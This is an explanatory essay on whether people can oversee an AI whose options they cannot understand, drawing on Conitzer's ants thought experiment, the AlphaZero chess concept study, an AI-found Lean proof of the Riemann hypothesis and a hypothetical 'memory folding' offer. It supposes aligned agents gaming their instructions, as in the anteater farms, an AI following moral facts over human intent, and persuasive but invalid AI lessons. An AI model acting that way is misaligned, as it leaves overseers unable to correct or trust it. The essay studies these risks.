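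People may have no preference at all about something they do not understand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that predicting how someone's preferences extend to a new option requires knowing the reasons and values behind them. For example, a woman who prefers handwritten letters to emails might also prefer a letter that a robot copies out in ink if she cares about the look of the handwriting, but not if she cares about the effort. If none of her reasons applied to a new option, she would have no basis for a preference about it.

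When asked what they prefer, people often answer even if they don't understand the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how people choose between options they can't compare. They first rule out any option that is clearly worse than another, then pick from the rest by some secondary rule, often partly at random. An AI system that treated such an answer as a real preference would be acting on a nearly random choice. Asking again later could reveal this, because the answer might change.

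### Ants with human helpers

Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI, one roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, would probably have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts describe poorly. No human can give a direct example, because describing an option requires having thought of it.

Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer assumes that the humans obey and that neither species improves its brain, then presents short memoirs by humans living under different instructions.

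| What the humans may do | What happens | What the ants give up |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand | Humans build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and watch colonies die of one | Anything that depends on knowledge ants lack |
| Study freely, but only inform the ants | Humans report where food and predators are. They can't explain infection, and a fungus spreads | Any help they can't understand well enough to use |
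| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | Humans lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal | The remedies most likely to work |
| Anything that leaves "sacred" things such as the Ant Hill unchanged | Humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth | Any change to the sacred things, even one they might have liked |
| Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | Humans send some ants off at close to the speed of light, so that they see other colonies' futures | Control over the decision |

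Protecting sacred things is the least burdensome option for the ants, and Conitzer accepts that some people would find the result tolerable. But the ants would have to know in advance which of their concepts will never need to change. If Americans in 1950 had treated as sacred the idea that a person with a beating heart is alive, they could not have later adopted the brain-death standard.

The council is closest to what an optimist wants, because it tries to follow the ants' wishes. But its question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand spaceships would need a very different mind, and we might learn nothing from its wishes about those of actual ants. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would replace the ants' idea of what is good with the humans' own.

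This would matter less if moral realism were true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A superintelligent AI might discover those facts better than people could. But it would then follow the facts rather than human intent, and people might not like what the facts were. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards.

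Conitzer suggests that aligning such an AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term adapts "NP-complete", computer scientists' name for a family of problems they don't expect to solve both exactly and quickly. They still find good enough answers to many of those problems, so people might likewise be able to align an AI well enough without solving all of philosophy.

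### How large the gap would have to be

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people want, may have a less extreme AI in mind. One possibility Conitzer describes is that AI might be only slightly better than the best humans, so that a talented person could nearly match it on one topic after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully take part in decisions. Because humans appeared so recently, Conitzer doubts that they are already near the limit of intelligence. Conitzer also doubts that they can learn to understand everything. A century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it.

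AI could also be dangerous without being far ahead of people in every way. It might be much faster, much better at engineering, or very good at imitating people without understanding much. The difficulty would then be controlling what it did, and people could probably still describe most of its options. An AI that isn't superintelligent might also be able to build one that is. The weaker system might help with alignment, but it would probably understand as little as people do about how its successor sees things.

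People would have the most useful role if an AI knew far more physics and neuroscience than anyone but didn't know what it is like to be a person. The standard comparison is with a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what red looks like. People would have information the AI needed, even if they understood little of its plans.

Conitzer's argument is therefore a problem for optimists only if AI gets very far ahead of people in general understanding. Optimists who accept that this may happen can still reply that people can learn new concepts, that they can judge results without understanding how they were achieved, that small steps can take them a long way, or that AI can leave alone whatever nobody can evaluate.

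To test these replies, suppose an AI system offers to "fold" people's memories. Folding doesn't erase or add memories, or make them clearer or fainter. The system says that the closest human words are "sharing" and "forgiving", that neither is very close, and that almost everyone who accepts will be glad they did. A real case could be harder, because people might not understand even this much.

### Learning new concepts

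Humans, unlike ants, have language and can ask questions. Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them, whereas AI can communicate with us. Trade also needs few shared concepts, since an ant would only have to understand "go over there and we won't kill you". But accepting a bargain takes less understanding than guiding what a helper does, and an ant that understood that offer still couldn't say whether it wanted an antifungal.

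People can learn some concepts from machines. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that led to a plan of play, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas.

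| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to attack with a bishop and then retreat it, just to provoke a pawn move that would make a queen sacrifice work later. The grandmaster chose a more natural square, then called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

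Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the percentages imply 13 right answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, with the fourth player gaining just one. The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. At least one idea, giving up material for space, didn't get across. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first puzzle rejected its move in a later one.

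The players also already knew what winning was, so they could accept a strange sacrifice because it led to a better position. People facing a moral question have no agreed standard for checking a new moral concept.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn. Their demonstration instead gave a language model new words for concepts people already understood, the length and variety of its answers. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AI could act as a tutor, tracking what a learner knows and introducing ideas just beyond it. They acknowledge that this depends on a cooperative system, and that it is hard to check a lesson when the knowledge is beyond any human. Learners might not notice a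 bad lesson, since a fluent explanation can persuade people without being valid, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns.

Some distinctions may be impossible to teach. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ideas that people would be unlikely to think of but could grasp once told, and distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It shows mathematically that there are more possible distinctions among a model's idealised internal states than finite descriptions to express them. Distinctions of the second kind are therefore possible, but it is not known whether any trained model uses them. The AlphaZero ideas that the grandmasters learned were of the first kind.

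The people best placed to say whether they had understood the lesson would be those who had already accepted folding, and they would be judging with folded memories. The philosopher L. A. Paul made a similar point about parenthood in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Nobody can know beforehand what having a child will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about. But people considering parenthood can at least watch many parents and ask them about it in words both understand.

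### Judging results without following the means

Patients regularly choose treatments they can't explain. Someone can want a new hip without knowing how surgeons fit one, because they know what it is like to walk without pain.

Mathematicians now have an extreme case of something they do not understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they were confident it was correct (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yet nobody has read it all. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute,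 we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

People can accept the Riemann Hypothesis result because they can state it exactly. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, which also fits in a sentence.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and that this one doesn't. They are right that it lacks something for anyone who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether it is.

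The means can also matter morally. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants to spear them. The ants can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm. If they judged only by results, they would see one dead anteater after another and approve, even though some of the anteaters eat ants before the humans spear them.

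People cannot judge a technology by its results when nobody can describe those results. They could ask whether those with folded memories slept better, recognised their families and kept their jobs. Even if the answer to each question were yes, people would still not know what had happened to their memories or whether they should mind.

### Long chains of small steps

A child who can only count can't follow an explanation of calculus, but may understand it ten years later if each lesson builds on the one before. If AI introduces its ideas in the same way, people might eventually understand things that seem impossible to explain now.

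*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that a person can understand a strategy only by breaking it into steps that are each simple enough for a human to handle, and that some strategies can't be broken down this way. Its main example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The example is weak, because experts first took the move for a mistake but later came to see its strength.

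Even when every step is small enough, there may be too many of them. Reading the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Length seems to be the main obstacle, because mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. They may eventually produce a shorter version, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants the profession to give more credit for such work. But understanding would then come after the result, and people judging each step of delegation need it beforehand.

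People can also agree to a series of small steps without choosing the overall result. Smartphone users in China granted one permission after another, each harmless enough, and later realised that companies could build a profile from them. *Automation Without Understanding* warns that it could similarly become normal, over time, for governments to make important decisions whose real logic the people responsible cannot understand.

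Suppose the AI system offers folding in monthly steps, each folding 1% of the memories still unfolded. People could try one step, notice almost no difference and agree to the next. After 100 months, about 63% of their memories would be folded, though they had never agreed to a change larger than 1%. Their standards might also have shifted, as happens with adaptive preferences.

One safeguard would be to compare each stage with the starting point as well as with the month before, and to have some people stay unfolded to judge the others. That would catch obvious harm. But if the two groups disagreed about whether folding had been a good idea, it isn't clear whose preference the AI system should follow.

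### Leaving alone what nobody can evaluate

People could tell AI systems not to do anything that no human can evaluate. To rule out an option, they would only need to recognise that they didn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that an inability to understand an advanced AI may itself be useful to know, because it could serve as a signal to stop.

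This rule preserves human intent better than the other replies do, because people can already form the wish "don't do what we can't judge." But it can also block help, as it did when the ants' humans could not use an antifungal.

The rule is also hard to apply. An action can look familiar and still have effects that nobody can evaluate. Conitzer notes that humans who may only redirect ants could redirect them towards anteaters to enjoy saving them. Somebody also has to decide which options people cannot evaluate. If people decide, a persuasive explanation may convince them that they understand an option when they don't. If the AI system decides, people have to trust its judgment of what they can understand.

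People could relax the rule by allowing trials with a few volunteers when the change is reversible. That would work for a new drug, because the volunteers could describe its effects in words everyone understands. But a volunteer whose memories had been folded and then unfolded might be unable to describe the difference, or might not remember it.

Under the strict rule, the AI system would never offer folding. If folding would have prevented dementia, people would go on getting it. The system would be following a real human wish, but one formed without knowing what was being turned down.
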